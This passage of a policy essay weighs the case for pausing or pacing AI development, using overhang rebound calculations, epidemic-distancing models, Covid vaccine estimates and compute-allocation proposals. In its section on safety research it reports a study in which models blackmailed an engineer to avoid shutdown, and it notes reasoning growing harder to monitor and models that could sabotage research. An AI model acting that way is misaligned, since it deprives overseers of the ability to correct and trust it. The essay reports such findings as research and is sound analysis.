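| 0.8 | 2.6 | 2.3 months | 2.4 months |
| 1 (return model) | 3.0 | 2 months | None |

The faster progress lasts only until developers have caught up, so its effect depends on where the dangerous capabilities lie. Suppose that the dangerous range is half a power of ten wide. Without a pause, developers always take six months to cross it. With the pause and a catch-up fraction of 0.8, the results are:

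| Dangerous range, in powers of ten above the paused level | Time to cross it after the pause | How much later developers enter it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 2.3 months | 12 months |
| 0.8 to 1.3 | 2.3 months | 6.1 months |
| 1.0 to 1.5 | 3.8 months | 4.6 months |
| 1.5 to 2.0 | 6 months | 2.4 months |

The speed-up does the most harm if the dangerous range lies just above the level at which training stopped, which in this example means within the first 1.3 powers of ten. If the range begins 1.5 powers of ten above that level, the rebound ends before developers reach it, and they cross it at the usual speed, a little later than they would have without the pause.

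Progress is unlikely to be as even as the example assumes. The first large run after the pause might bring half of the regained progress, 0.4 powers of ten, in a single step. Developers would then cross a range starting at the paused level in about three weeks, with no models from most of that range to study.

But the pause also gives people more time before they reach the range. In the top row of the table, they gain twelve months before the range and lose 3.7 months inside it, so the pause is harmful on balance only if a month inside is worth more than about three months before. In the second row, they gain only 6.1 months and lose the same 3.7, so the threshold falls to about 1.7 months. A range at the upper end of the rebound is the worst case for a pause in this example, because the crossing is just as fast and the delay before it is shorter.

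### A virus that improves during distancing

The closest epidemic counterpart to an overhang is a virus that becomes more infectious during distancing, which the standard SIR model rules out. *Interplay between evolutionary and epidemic time scales challenges the outcome of control* (Lamata-Otín, Arenas and colleagues, 2026) adds this possibility to the model and finds that lifting distancing too early can lead to a higher peak than never distancing at all.

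In their model, each infected person meets ten others a day and stays infectious for a week on average. Each strain of the virus has its own probability of passing to a susceptible contact, and mutations change this probability by small steps, upwards and downwards equally often. The strains that spread more easily infect more people, so the average probability rises even though mutation itself has no direction. If λ₀ is the starting probability, k the number of daily contacts, D the speed of mutation and ε the share of normal transmission that distancing leaves, the average after t days of distancing is approximately

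λ(t) = λ₀ + ½ ε k D t²

The square of t appears because the strains differ more and more as time passes, which gives selection more to work with.

A rough calculation can use one of the mutation speeds that Lamata-Otín and colleagues simulated (D = 10⁻⁶). It assumes that R0 starts at 2, one person in a thousand is infected, and distancing cuts transmission to 60 percent of normal. After 60 days, the virus would have an R0 of about 2.8 if contacts returned to normal, and only about 6 percent of people would have caught it. If distancing ended then, the formula for the SIR peak gives a later peak of about 25 percent of the population infected at once, compared with 15 percent for an unrestrained epidemic of the original virus. The 15 percent is too low, because the virus would also evolve somewhat in an unrestrained epidemic. But the researchers' simulations include this evolution, and lifting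 distancing early can still give the higher peak. Distancing keeps the epidemic small for longer, so the virus has more time to evolve while nearly everyone can still catch it.

They derived an approximate formula for how one more day of distancing changes the later peak. For distancing that lasts τ days, it is

change in peak per extra day = −μ (1 − ε) i + (ε k²/μ) D τ × ln(R0 s)/R0²

Here μ is the recovery rate, i is the share of people who are infectious, and i, s and R0 take their values on the day distancing is lifted. The negative term represents suppression, the immunity that builds up while distancing holds transmission down, and it is proportional to i. The positive term represents evolution, which makes the virus more infectious with every extra day.

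Early on, very few people are infectious, so suppression has less effect than evolution. In the example above, one more day of distancing on day 30 lowers the later peak by less than 0.02 percentage points through suppression and raises it by about 0.2 through evolution. As infections grow, suppression eventually has the larger effect, and from then on each extra day of distancing lowers the later peak.

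The worst time to lift distancing is when the two terms are equal, which in the example is after roughly ten weeks. A simpler formula in the paper, which leaves out the ordinary growth of infections, gives about thirteen, so the timing is approximate. If distancing lasts long enough, the epidemic peaks before distancing ends, and extending it further does not change the peak. Lamata-Otín and colleagues still found a worst duration when they varied the assumptions. It was shorter when the virus had a higher R0 or distancing was stricter. Stricter distancing also reduced the extra height of the peak.

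The type of restraint matters too. Keeping people apart slows the virus's evolution, since strains compete by spreading from person to person. Drugs that shorten the infection can reduce R0 by the same amount, but early in the outbreak they do not slow evolution. Similarly, a pause that stops only large training runs would leave companies with more improvements ready when it ends than a pause that also limits the computing power for research on algorithms.

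The comparison has limits. In the virus model, long distancing works better than short distancing because people gradually become immune. The numerical example of a one-year pause includes no equivalent of this immunity, and whether AI development has one is a separate question. Without it, making the pause longer never makes the rebound gentler. If the catch-up fraction stayed at 0.8 and catching up still took six months, a two-year pause would lead to a speed of 4.2 powers of ten a year instead of 2.6. The virus also evolves through the infections that distancing fails to prevent, whereas chips would improve during a pause largely because people want them for other purposes.

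### What the argument has to assume

A pause makes matters worse only if the inputs to training keep improving and developers can use the improvements quickly afterwards. Better chips alone would not produce a catch-up fraction of 0.8. If each dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation every year, chips improve by 0.15 powers of ten during a one-year pause, or 15 percent of the progress lost in the example. The rest of the catch-up has to come from higher spending and better algorithms. Over ten years, the same rate of improvement would allow 29 times as much computation at the old budget, so an overhang from hardware alone is a greater worry for long pauses than for a six-month halt.

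New chips can also run more copies of a finished model. A commenter on AI Impacts' post estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 graphics processors and that a single copy can run on about eight. The training chips could therefore run more than a thousand copies. If the number of chips keeps growing during a pause, the first new model afterwards could start with more copies than it would have without the pause.

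People disagree about whether limiting computing power would speed up work on algorithms. *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI*, an essay from March 2026, argues that under a ban on new data centres the existing ones would keep running, and money would go into better research with the chips already installed. AI Impacts considers this shift unlikely because staff who work on larger training runs can't easily turn to inventing algorithms, that research isn't limited by money, and companies would probably have made faster progress on algorithms already if they could. The last point seems weaker than the others, because a company that expects many more chips next year has little reason to look for ways of managing without them. A cap might therefore lead it to methods it would otherwise have ignored. If some of these also worked at larger scale, they would add to the jump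 when the cap ended.

Some ways of slowing AI avoid this problem. AI Impacts points out that policies which make computing power more expensive or slow the spread of ideas do not leave developers with unused resources. The argument for such an overhang is strongest when a policy caps training runs while everything else continues.

The view also depends on the restraint ending suddenly. If the government raised a ceiling step by step, so that the regained progress in the example came back over two years instead of six months, the speed after the pause would be 1.4 powers of ten a year, and half a power of ten would take 4.3 months instead of 2.3. If the ceiling stayed in place and nobody evaded it, the unused capacity would not matter. Belrose doubted that governments would end a pause gradually. She expected that as countries outside the pause caught up, there would be political pressure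 to lift it as soon as possible. How a restraint ends depends on politics rather than on the growth of chips and algorithms.

Finally, the view requires steeper progress to do more harm than the delay does good. AI Impacts argues that time is more useful when developers are close to very dangerous models, because researchers then have stronger models to study and people better understand what they are facing. But in Samuel's three routes, the spike after the long pause was as sharp as the immediate one, and it still left a much smaller risk gap if protection had grown in the meantime. Critics who expect a pause to do harm therefore have to hold that people would achieve little during it, or that a month near the dangerous level is worth several months further from it.

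*Contra Leicht on AI pauses* questions how much the extra steepness matters, arguing that progress will accelerate far more when AI systems do research without humans than it would through any overhang. If automated research made progress ten times as fast as in the example, half a power of ten would take 18 days without any pause. After the pause, with research at its present speed, it would take 2.3 months. On that view, the climb becomes steep once AI takes over the research, even without a pause.

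## The view that delay lowers the danger because protection can be built meanwhile

Distancing that ends early achieves little in the SIR model because nothing else changes while it lasts. During the Covid-19 pandemic, however, vaccines arrived before most Americans had caught the virus. People who want to slow AI hope that researchers and governments could likewise use a delay to build protection, so that a given capability is less dangerous when it comes.

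### Vaccines that arrived during the delay

Vaccines and changes in behaviour together saved close to 800,000 American lives between February 2020 and February 2024, according to *The Impact of Vaccines and Behavior on US Cumulative Deaths from COVID-19* (Atkeson and Kissler, 2024). Behaviour here covers both official restrictions and people's own caution.

Their method starts with blood samples. Infection and vaccination both produce antibodies against one part of the virus, but only infection produces antibodies against another part, so a laboratory can recognise people who have had a vaccine but not the virus. The samples suggest that only 11.5 percent of Americans had caught the virus by December 2020, and that about 68 percent got a vaccine before their first infection.

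A short calculation then gives the lives saved. In 2021, a first infection killed about 0.5 percent of unvaccinated people. Atkeson and Kissler assume that the vaccine protected three quarters of those who received it. With 332 million Americans, this gives

0.68 × 0.75 × 0.005 × 332 million ≈ 847,000

The calculation assumes that these people would otherwise have caught the virus unprotected. That is reasonable, since an estimated 94 percent of Americans had caught it by late 2022.

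For their main estimate, they extended the SIR model to include new variants, vaccination and immunity that wears off. People in the model become more careful when daily deaths rise and relax when deaths fall. Once the model matched recorded deaths and blood samples, they ran it again without vaccines and then without any caution.

| Scenario | Deaths over four years |
|---|---|
| Caution and vaccines (what happened) | 1,180,000 |
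| Caution, no vaccines | 1,979,000 |
| Vaccines, no caution | 3,345,000 |

The difference between the first two rows is the estimate of lives saved. Without vaccines, caution would have postponed infections, but nearly everyone would eventually have had a first infection with no protection. Without caution, most people would have caught the virus by late summer 2020, before vaccination began at the end of that year. Atkeson and Kissler don't claim the two million lives saved that the last row might suggest, because they think people would have stayed at home long before deaths reached that scenario's peak of more than 60,000 a day, whatever the government did.

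The delay did some good even apart from the vaccines, because people who caught the virus later were less likely to die. The death rate for first infections was about 1 percent in 2020, 0.5 percent in 2021, and 0.15 percent once the Omicron variant had taken over. Doctors had time to learn how to treat the disease, but part of the improvement came from a milder variant, which nobody could have planned.

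In the SIR model, a vaccine that arrives during the delay can greatly lower the later peak. With an R0 of 3, distancing that ended with 99 percent of people still susceptible led to a later peak of 29.5 percent. If a perfect vaccine had reached 60 percent of the population by then, leaving 39 percent susceptible, the peak would be about 0.5 percent. The real vaccines were less effective against infection, because immunity faded and new variants got around it. Most Americans caught the virus anyway, but their first infection was much less likely to kill them. Supporters of an AI slowdown have something close to this kind of protection in mind, since they mostly expect the dangerous capabilities to arrive eventually.

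In March 2020, nobody knew whether the delay would last long enough. Atkeson and Kissler cite a 2006 study of pandemic influenza which concluded that vaccines would have almost no effect if vaccination began more than 120 days after the world's first case. Covid-19 vaccines took more than a year and still helped greatly, because people stayed careful for much longer than earlier epidemics had led experts to expect. Their caution did weaken, and the model matches the waves of deaths from late 2020 onwards only if people respond to deaths about a third as strongly as before.

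Atkeson and Kissler write that slowing the virus came at "a tremendous economic, social, and human cost", but their estimate covers only deaths. They think that better data and cheap tests could have made some of the long closures of schools and workplaces unnecessary. They also say that the number of infections is uncertain, that there is hardly any reliable data on behaviour, and that their rule for how people respond to deaths is a simplification. The figure of 800,000 depends on that rule, since nobody can observe what people would have done without vaccines. Atkeson (2023), in *The Impact of Vaccines and Behavior on U.S. Cumulative Deaths from COVID-19*, used an earlier version of the model for the period up to June 2023 and got a similar figure of 748,600.

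### Carlsmith's case for restraint

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, makes the corresponding argument about AI in his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*. He uses the term "capability restraint" for slowing or steering AI development when safety requires it. He argues that making AI safe takes time, and that at each stage developers need enough time to ensure that the systems they build next won't destroy humanity. AI systems may come to do most of the safety research quickly, but how much time they have will still matter.

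Carlsmith accepts that people would die during a delay if safe superintelligence could have cured their diseases or prevented other catastrophes. About 60 million people, or 0.75 percent of the world's population, die each year. He puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at 0.1 percent. Even if safe superintelligence would prevent all these deaths and catastrophes, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of losing control of AI by 0.1 to 1 percentage points, depending on how much weight one gives to people alive today and to humanity's future. He thinks researchers could easily achieve that reduction each year for some years, though perhaps not for decades, because they would make the easiest discoveries first.

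Bostrom's models lead to shorter delays partly because he assumes that people now alive face a 2.5 percent risk of death each year. If we count only those people, justifying a year's delay would take a reduction in the danger from AI more than three times as large as with Carlsmith's lower figure. Both calculations depend on how fast the danger falls during the delay, so even a very high risk is no reason to wait if waiting doesn't reduce it.

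Carlsmith also worries that international restraint might concentrate power in whoever enforces it, that democracies might lose their lead to authoritarian states, and that an overhang might release accumulated progress into a society that had not adapted to it. He still concludes that people should prepare to slow AI down and that even limited success could matter a great deal.

### The reply to the overhang argument

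*Against "argument from overhang risk"*, an essay written in August 2023, argues that critics who say a pause does harm need two claims. The first is that most progress in alignment comes from studying models close to superhuman ability. The second, which the essay disputes, is that the rebound after a pause is so fast that researchers reach a given capability having learned less than they would have without the pause.

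The essay argues that a pause would reduce demand for nearly everything AI progress needs. Chip makers would invest less, fewer people would enter the field, and companies would build less of the software and organisation that large training runs require. Much of this work has to happen in a certain order, so companies couldn't make up for it all at once afterwards. If the last stretch before superintelligence would take only a couple of years anyway, the rebound after a pause would have to be over in months for researchers to lose much time with advanced models. The essay considers such a fast rebound unlikely.

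A commenter replied with a calculation for a three-year pause. If three new generations of graphics chips appear, each four times as good as the last, the same money buys 64 times as much computation. If algorithms improve equally fast, the factor is 4,096, and if companies also double their spending every year, it is about 32,000. The hardware factor of 64 is much too high for a typical three years. Between 2006 and 2021, the computation a dollar could buy doubled about every two and a half years, which gives a factor of 2.3 over three years. With that figure, the commenter's other assumptions would still give a factor of nearly 1,200, so most of the increase comes from algorithms and spending, the two inputs a pause would be most likely to slow.

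The disagreement is partly about what would be paused. The essay's reasoning fits a broad halt that makes investors and chip makers expect less business. Another commenter thought governments would only agree to cap the largest training runs. The commenter expected about 90 percent of the overhang to remain under such a cap, because businesses would still buy chips to run existing models and research would continue. The essay also points out that a pause delays any dangerous AI that would otherwise arrive during it, whatever happens afterwards, and this holds for either policy.

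### The risk gap after a pause

The illustration below extends the earlier example of a one-year pause to include protection. Its numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real quantities.

Suppose that protection is expressed as the highest capability people could handle safely, in powers of ten of effective compute. Suppose also that protection grows at a steady rate p, whether or not anyone is training new models. As before, T is the length of the pause and c the catch-up fraction. Once the rebound is over, developers reach every level of capability later than they would have by (1 − c) × T, and protection has grown during that extra time. At any given capability, the risk gap is therefore smaller by

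p × (1 − c) × T

If protection grows by half a power of ten a year, a one-year pause with a catch-up fraction of 0.8 makes the gap between capability and protection 0.1 powers of ten smaller, equivalent to 2.4 months of safety work. With a catch-up fraction of 1, there is no lasting gain, because capability and protection on any later date are what they would have been without the pause. This case is the closest AI counterpart to distancing that ends early in the SIR model.

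Even then, developers pass each level during the rebound later than they otherwise would. Suppose they catch up completely in six months, and a crucial defence will be ready in month 10. Without a pause, developers would reach a level half a power of ten above today's in month 6, before the defence exists. With the pause, they would reach it in month 14. But they would reach a level 1.5 powers of ten above today's in month 18 in both cases. As with the vaccines, the benefit depends on whether protection arrives during the delay.

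The assumption that protection grows at the same rate during a pause is doubtful. Let r be the speed of safety progress during the pause as a share of its normal speed. The gain, measured in time at the normal speed, becomes

(r − c) × T

For a one-year pause, the gains in months of normal safety work are:

| Speed of safety work in the pause | c = 0 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.8 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
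| None (r = 0) | 0 | −6 | −9.6 | −12 |
| Half (r = 0.5) | 6 | 0 | −3.6 | −6 |
| Normal (r = 1) | 12 | 6 | 2.4 | 0 |
| One and a half times (r = 1.5) | 18 | 12 | 8.4 | 6 |

A pause lowers the later risk gap if the share of its normal speed that safety work keeps (r) is larger than the share of lost capability that developers regain (c). If developers regain 80 percent, safety work has to continue at more than 80 percent of its usual speed. Belrose's objection that researchers need new models implies a low r, and the overhang argument implies a high c. Either can cancel the benefit of a pause if the other value is near the middle, and together they make a pause clearly harmful. Even with complete catch-up, a pause can still help if it makes safety work faster than normal, for example because companies move staff and computing power to it.

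The calculation assumes that safety work returns to its normal speed during the rebound. If researchers learn more in a month with advanced models than in a month with older ones, a fast rebound also reduces how much they learn, and the table leaves out this loss. Protection may even decline during a pause. Carlsmith points out that technical knowledge rarely gets worse with time, but power over AI could become more concentrated in the meantime.

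### Safety research on models that already exist

Since Belrose made her objection in 2023, researchers have published a good deal of work on older models, which gives some idea of how much they can learn without better ones.

In 2025, Anthropic found that AI models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in invented scenarios, with some blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause and a remedy, mostly by further training two existing Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. They concluded that the cause was a gap in the safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations, while the scenarios let a model act on its own with software tools.

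They first trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI system behaves properly in a similar scenario. Misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also included good reasons for behaving properly, it fell to about 3 percent. A much smaller set of conversations, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives careful advice, worked equally well. These conversations were unlike the test, but they also improved behaviour on a broader audit, where the examples that resembled the test did not help much.

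Sonnet 4 drafted and revised the advice conversations. The most important step was the last, in which it rewrote its answers to fit Anthropic's written principles for the model. Without that step, misbehaviour was 19 percent. So researchers greatly improved a model's behaviour with the model's own help, and didn't need a more capable one.

But the same work partly supports Belrose. Conversation-based safety training was good enough while people mainly used the models for conversation, and its failure became visible only when models could act for themselves. If AI development had paused in 2023, researchers might have spent a long time refining methods that would soon prove inadequate. They could have looked for such failures by giving the older models tools, but those models were worse at using tools, so there would have been fewer failures to find.

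Kutasov and colleagues say their tests cover a small number of scenarios and can't rule out harmful behaviour in others. They don't fully understand why some of the methods work, and have no systematic evidence about how the methods will perform as models grow more capable. They also say that a failure such as blackmail would not be catastrophic at current levels of capability, and that aligning superintelligent models remains unsolved.

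AI systems can now do some of this research too. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, 2026) built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and gave each one of ten known failures to reduce, such as deception or giving in to attempts to get around a model's rules. Each automated researcher searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour on a single chip, and tried to improve on the result. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers who had up to eight hours each. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the automated researchers had trained.

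This suggests that safety work could go faster than normal during a pause, at least for a time. The experiments are tiny compared with a frontier training run, so a cap on large runs would not affect them. A stricter pause that barred companies from using existing models for research would slow safety work too, unless it exempted that work. Carlsmith wants any restraint to allow automated alignment research and the computing power it needs.

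However, researchers can already measure all ten failures with public tests. Chen and colleagues chose them partly because such tests can show whether a remedy works even if human judges would be fooled. The failures that people fear most in future systems may have no such test. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, originally a document for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) considers most current models fairly well aligned but remains very worried about later ones. If that is right, researchers could succeed at nearly everything they attempt with current models and still be unable to prevent the most serious failures in later ones.

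More capable models can also weaken existing protection. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a change of direction in Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models. Many safety checks rely on reading the reasoning that a model writes down before it answers. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. A commenter on the 2023 overhang essay had feared this and counted it as a reason to favour a pause on training larger models.

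The team used to aim for a full understanding of how neural networks work. Over the past year it has moved towards research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitors that inspect a model's internal activity. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change in 2025, explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Lindsey reports that the new monitors are already in use but not yet reliable enough to be the main defence, and that alignment training often affects behaviour only in narrow settings.

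This evidence supports arguments both for and against a pause. New models gave the team urgent problems that it could not have studied on older ones, including real incidents in which AI systems attacked other people's computers. But long projects are harder to finish when the models keep changing. A halt would give slower research a chance to produce something useful before the models it studies are out of date.

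The work of 2025 and 2026 makes it hard to believe that safety research stops when capability stops advancing. It is much weaker evidence about the second or third year of a pause, because newer models kept appearing and supplying new problems. If researchers make the easiest discoveries first, the table above implies a best length for a pause. Suppose that safety work runs at one and a half times its normal speed in the first year and at half speed in the second, with a catch-up fraction of 0.8. The first year gains 8.4 months and the second loses 3.6, so a two-year pause does less good than a one-year pause. The best time to end the pause is when safety work slows to the catch-up fraction of its normal speed.

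### Halts that last until conditions are met

A pause with a fixed end date would end whether or not safety research had succeeded, so some proposals tie the end to safety itself. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with today's methods to kill everyone, has drafted such a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would postpone superintelligence until people have developed and put in place the necessary safeguards, which might take decades. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of training and ban dangerous research, but MIRI wants people to be able to keep using current, safe AI.

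The length of such a halt would depend on how people used the time. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI doubt that people at current levels of intelligence can solve alignment, and would rather make some people more intelligent first. Carlsmith expects that to take more than a decade even with help from AI, because the enhanced researchers don't exist yet and would still think at the speed of a human brain. He considers automated alignment research more promising, partly because he doubts a halt could last for decades. His main reason for that doubt is that secret work on algorithms is hard to detect.

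A single condition for ending a halt would not be enough to keep the risk gap small. Suppose that capability is one power of ten above protection when a halt begins, and protection grows by half a power of ten a year. After two years the gap closes and the halt ends. If the catch-up fraction is 0.8 and catching up takes six months, capability then rises by 4.2 powers of ten a year, and the gap returns to its original size in a little over three months. Meeting the condition for the old level of capability would not have shown whether people were ready for the next level.

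For this reason, Carlsmith wants restraint to continue at every new level, with developers having to show at each stage that the next is safe enough. He thinks it is misleading to picture a single pause in which researchers solve alignment, followed by a race that resumes unchanged. In the example, continued restraint would mean that capability could rise only as fast as protection, by half a power of ten a year, so no gap would open. By the definitions used here, this approach is closer to pacing than to a pause.

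Somebody has to decide whether developers have met the condition. Carlsmith suggests that within one country, companies could submit a safety case (a documented argument that a system is safe) to a regulator, as aircraft makers have to satisfy an aviation authority. This is harder between rival countries. An international inspector might need to know how a model works in detail, and the United States would expect anything a Chinese inspector learned to end up in Chinese models. Sharing all the methods openly would avoid this suspicion, but the leading country would lose its lead.

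Someone also has to measure whether the condition is met. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) acknowledges that nobody can claim progress in alignment without being able to measure it, and describes where each of the company's methods falls short. Vaccine makers could compare deaths among people with and without the vaccine, but AI developers can't run that kind of trial for a catastrophe that has never happened. They have to judge from how models behave in tests.

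Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, finds it still unclear what conditions should be met before limits on AI are relaxed, and surveys existing treaties for guidance. Some advocates of a halt want a strict condition, something close to proof that further development is safe. Carlsmith objects that other dangers continue while the world waits, so the decision should depend on how much safer another year would make AI. By his figures, a halt should continue if it is still lowering the risk by two percentage points a year, but end if it is lowering it by only a twentieth of a point, even if some danger remains.

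## The view that the dangerous range should be crossed slowly

Carlsmith's reasoning implies that a halt should continue as long as another year would make AI much safer. How much a year helps may depend on when it comes. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, Felipe Calero (2026) therefore argues that a slowdown should come while capability passes through the range where extra time is most useful, and that a short pause before that range does no good and may do harm. He isn't sure that slowing AI is or ever will be desirable.

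### Time inside the critical window

Calero uses the term "critical window" for the range of capability, just before serious danger, in which preparation does the most good. Different risks can have different windows. For mass unemployment, the window may open when AI first starts to replace workers, because politicians then have a reason to act and people can see which abilities are causing the change. For misaligned AI, it may open when models come close to the abilities that researchers fear. Researchers can then deliberately build models with the feared fault to study it, and the models are capable enough to help with the research.

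Staying just below the dangerous level is useful only if people use the time to work on the problem. It also gives thieves longer to steal a model and other developers longer to build their own, so idle months could increase the risk.

Suppose governments impose a six-month pause well before the window. If progress then resumes at its old speed, developers enter and leave the window six months later than they would have without the pause, and spend the same amount of time inside it. If they reach the window during a rebound, they spend less time inside it than if nobody had paused. Calero expects more harm from a longer or stricter pause, and less if the window is further away when the pause ends. He concludes that a restraint has to be in force while capability passes through the window. His example is a cap on training compute that starts before the window and rises slowly until developers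 have left it.

The invented figures from the earlier one-year pause can show how much it matters where policymakers place the window. Normal growth is one power of ten a year, and developers regain 80 percent of lost progress within six months. The window is half a power of ten wide. Policymakers expect it to begin half a power of ten above today's level, but their estimate may be too high or too low. Each restraint in the table sets developers back half a power of ten, through either a six-month pause or a year at half speed.

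| Restraint | Months inside if the window is 0.5 to 1.0, as expected | Months inside if it is 0.25 to 0.75 | Months inside if it is 0.75 to 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Pause now | 3.9 | 3.3 | 5.2 |
| Pause at 0.5 | 9.3 | 10.7 | 3.3 |
| Pause at 1.0 | 12 | 6 | 10.7 |
| Half speed from 0.5 to 1.0 | 12 | 9 | 7.7 |

Pausing now shortens the time inside the window in every column. A pause at 1.0 does as well as half speed if the policymakers are right about the window, and better if the window is higher than they thought. But if the window is lower, developers are already a quarter of an order of magnitude past it when they stop. Half speed is the only restraint that adds time inside the window in all three cases.

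So the example supports Calero's claim that the restraint must overlap the window, but he accepts that a pause in the right place can do that too. He thinks the best policy may be to slow down on the way into the window, stop there for a while, and then let capability rise slowly. He prefers adjustable limits mainly because nobody can place a pause exactly. A government that stops too early also learns nothing more about where the window is.

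His argument also assumes that people eventually finish preparing. In the example, after a year at half speed or a pause at 1.0, developers enter the dangerous range at nearly twice the normal speed, which is safe only if the preparation has succeeded by then.

### The comparison with the timing of distancing

Morris and colleagues found something similar for epidemics. A short, strict intervention has to come at the right moment, but mistiming does less harm when the measure is weak and lasting, much as with half speed in the table.

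Health officials can estimate from blood samples and R0 how close an epidemic is to its turning point, but nobody can calculate such a threshold for AI in advance. The critical window is a level of capability rather than a date, and nobody knows where it begins. Calero thinks people may be unsure even once they are in it. He also doubts that it has sharp edges, and expects preparation to become gradually more useful as the danger gets closer.

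Because the window is defined by a level of capability, a government could base its restrictions on measured capability instead of fixed dates. It would then not have to predict how fast AI will advance, though it would still have to guess the level at which AI becomes dangerous. The best level for preparation may also rise as researchers run out of things to learn from current models, and a complete stop could not adjust to that change.

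### Limits on computing power

Leicht divides pacing into three types. Input limits reduce the resources, such as compute, that developers put into making AI more capable. Safety gates require developers to meet a standard before they go further. Speed limits cap how much progress they can make in a given time. He wants governments to use all three in sequence. If nobody works out the details, he expects politicians to do something cruder when the speed of AI progress alarms them, such as shutting down one or two laboratories. He also points out that people can support pacing without supporting strict safety rules, since slower progress gives lawmakers and security teams time to react even without those rules.

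Compute is the easiest input to measure. Under Larsen and Dean's plan, each company would log every job that runs on its chips and classify it by whether it helps make AI more capable. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an independent auditor would check them. Work that improves both safety and capability would count as capability research. The plan would also shift compute away from capability research. In their illustration, capability research falls from 64 to 19 percent of a company's compute, the share for customers rises from 19 to 51 percent, and safeguards and other research rise from 4 to 11 percent each. Their estimate of a one-year delay assumes a slightly stricter cap of 15 percent on capability research.

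Companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They could get an outside firm to do some of the work, or describe capability research as something else. Larsen and Dean admit that their basic method would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, but think that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all compute, a company that reports 15 percent could be using 21 percent. That would be two fifths more than the cap allows, but only a third of the 64 percent in their example. The auditing would also be useful for other kinds of pacing. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could get around almost any restriction by doing the forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors.

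Calero would also limit each company's total research compute, because the final training run uses only about a tenth of it, according to one estimate for a single laboratory. His plan has a hard cap on this total, a tax that rises as a company approaches the cap, and a separate cap on single training runs, so that no company can use a year's allowance on one model. Companies with an approved safety case could have a higher cap. One drawback is that such a cap slows only the leading companies at first and lets the others catch up.

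The AI Futures Project suggests minimum shares instead, for example 70 percent of compute for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research. Regulators would find it hard to tell safety research from capability research, so companies would have to publish nearly everything they did with the 25 percent. A company that used this compute to improve its models would pay the full cost of the work and share the results with its competitors.

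According to the AI Futures Project, most of the time gained from a fixed limit comes at relatively low levels of capability. The group would rather have that time later, when the danger is greater and more capable AI can help with alignment and governance. It therefore wants governments to measure capability and adjust the shares.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, raises a more basic doubt about whether the benefit comes from slowing down at all. In Gan's economic model, a laboratory divides its growing stock of compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Moving compute from capability research to safety research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new capability arrives, but also prolongs exposure to danger at each capability level. Moving compute from customers to safety research does not change when new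 capabilities arrive.

If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent, taking compute from customers and doing most of the extra safety work early lowers it to 51 percent. If the chance is 25 percent, the same approach lowers it to 14 percent. The best rule Gan tested also cut capability research, but it lowered the chance by at most one more percentage point. Larsen and Dean would do almost the opposite, taking compute from capability research and giving most of it to customers.

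The result depends on the model's assumptions. The model includes a regulator who limits how long any capability can be delayed, so it doesn't test a very long slowdown. It also covers only knowledge that a laboratory can produce with compute. More compute doesn't speed up other kinds of protection, such as new laws.

### A wait before each model helps build the next

Amodei wants to slow down for the "most treacherous stretch of the journey", which is close to Calero's idea of a critical window. His main tool is the wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much stronger model to improve future ones. A government agency could extend the wait considerably. He compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away.

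Such a rule has little effect while models contribute little to research, but its effect grows as they contribute more. The AI Futures Project modelled its own nine-month version and found that it allowed faster progress at low levels of capability, and slower progress at high ones, than minimum shares of compute did. The group also says the rule would postpone the time when a model can sabotage research or pass its own aims to its successor. It adds that people who doubt that AI will greatly speed up its own development can accept the rule too, because it would have little effect if they are right.

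But the delays are modest. Lifland estimated them with the AI Futures Project's model of AI development, and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

| Length of the wait | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay until superintelligence |
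|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |

Lifland describes his figures as medians of wide distributions. He assumes that the 60-to-90-day rule starts in January 2027 and covers even small improvements. The two sets of estimates agree fairly well, but they come from one model, so any mistake in it would affect both.

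Gould and Bostock explain that the delay is short because researchers carry on with the best model they are allowed to use, which is only slightly behind the newest. Research also continues during Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining. Lifland estimates that this postponement will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the model behind this estimate slightly understates the delay.

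In his first essay on pacing, Amodei hoped for an extra year or two, far more than the four months from a 60-day wait. Häggström's analogy was a driver in fog who slowed from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour. After reading about the 14-day version, he wrote that 85 would have been a better figure than 50. If Calero is right about how much more people can do inside the critical window, four months there could still be worth more than a year well before it. Lifland calls the wait promising but wants a longer one.

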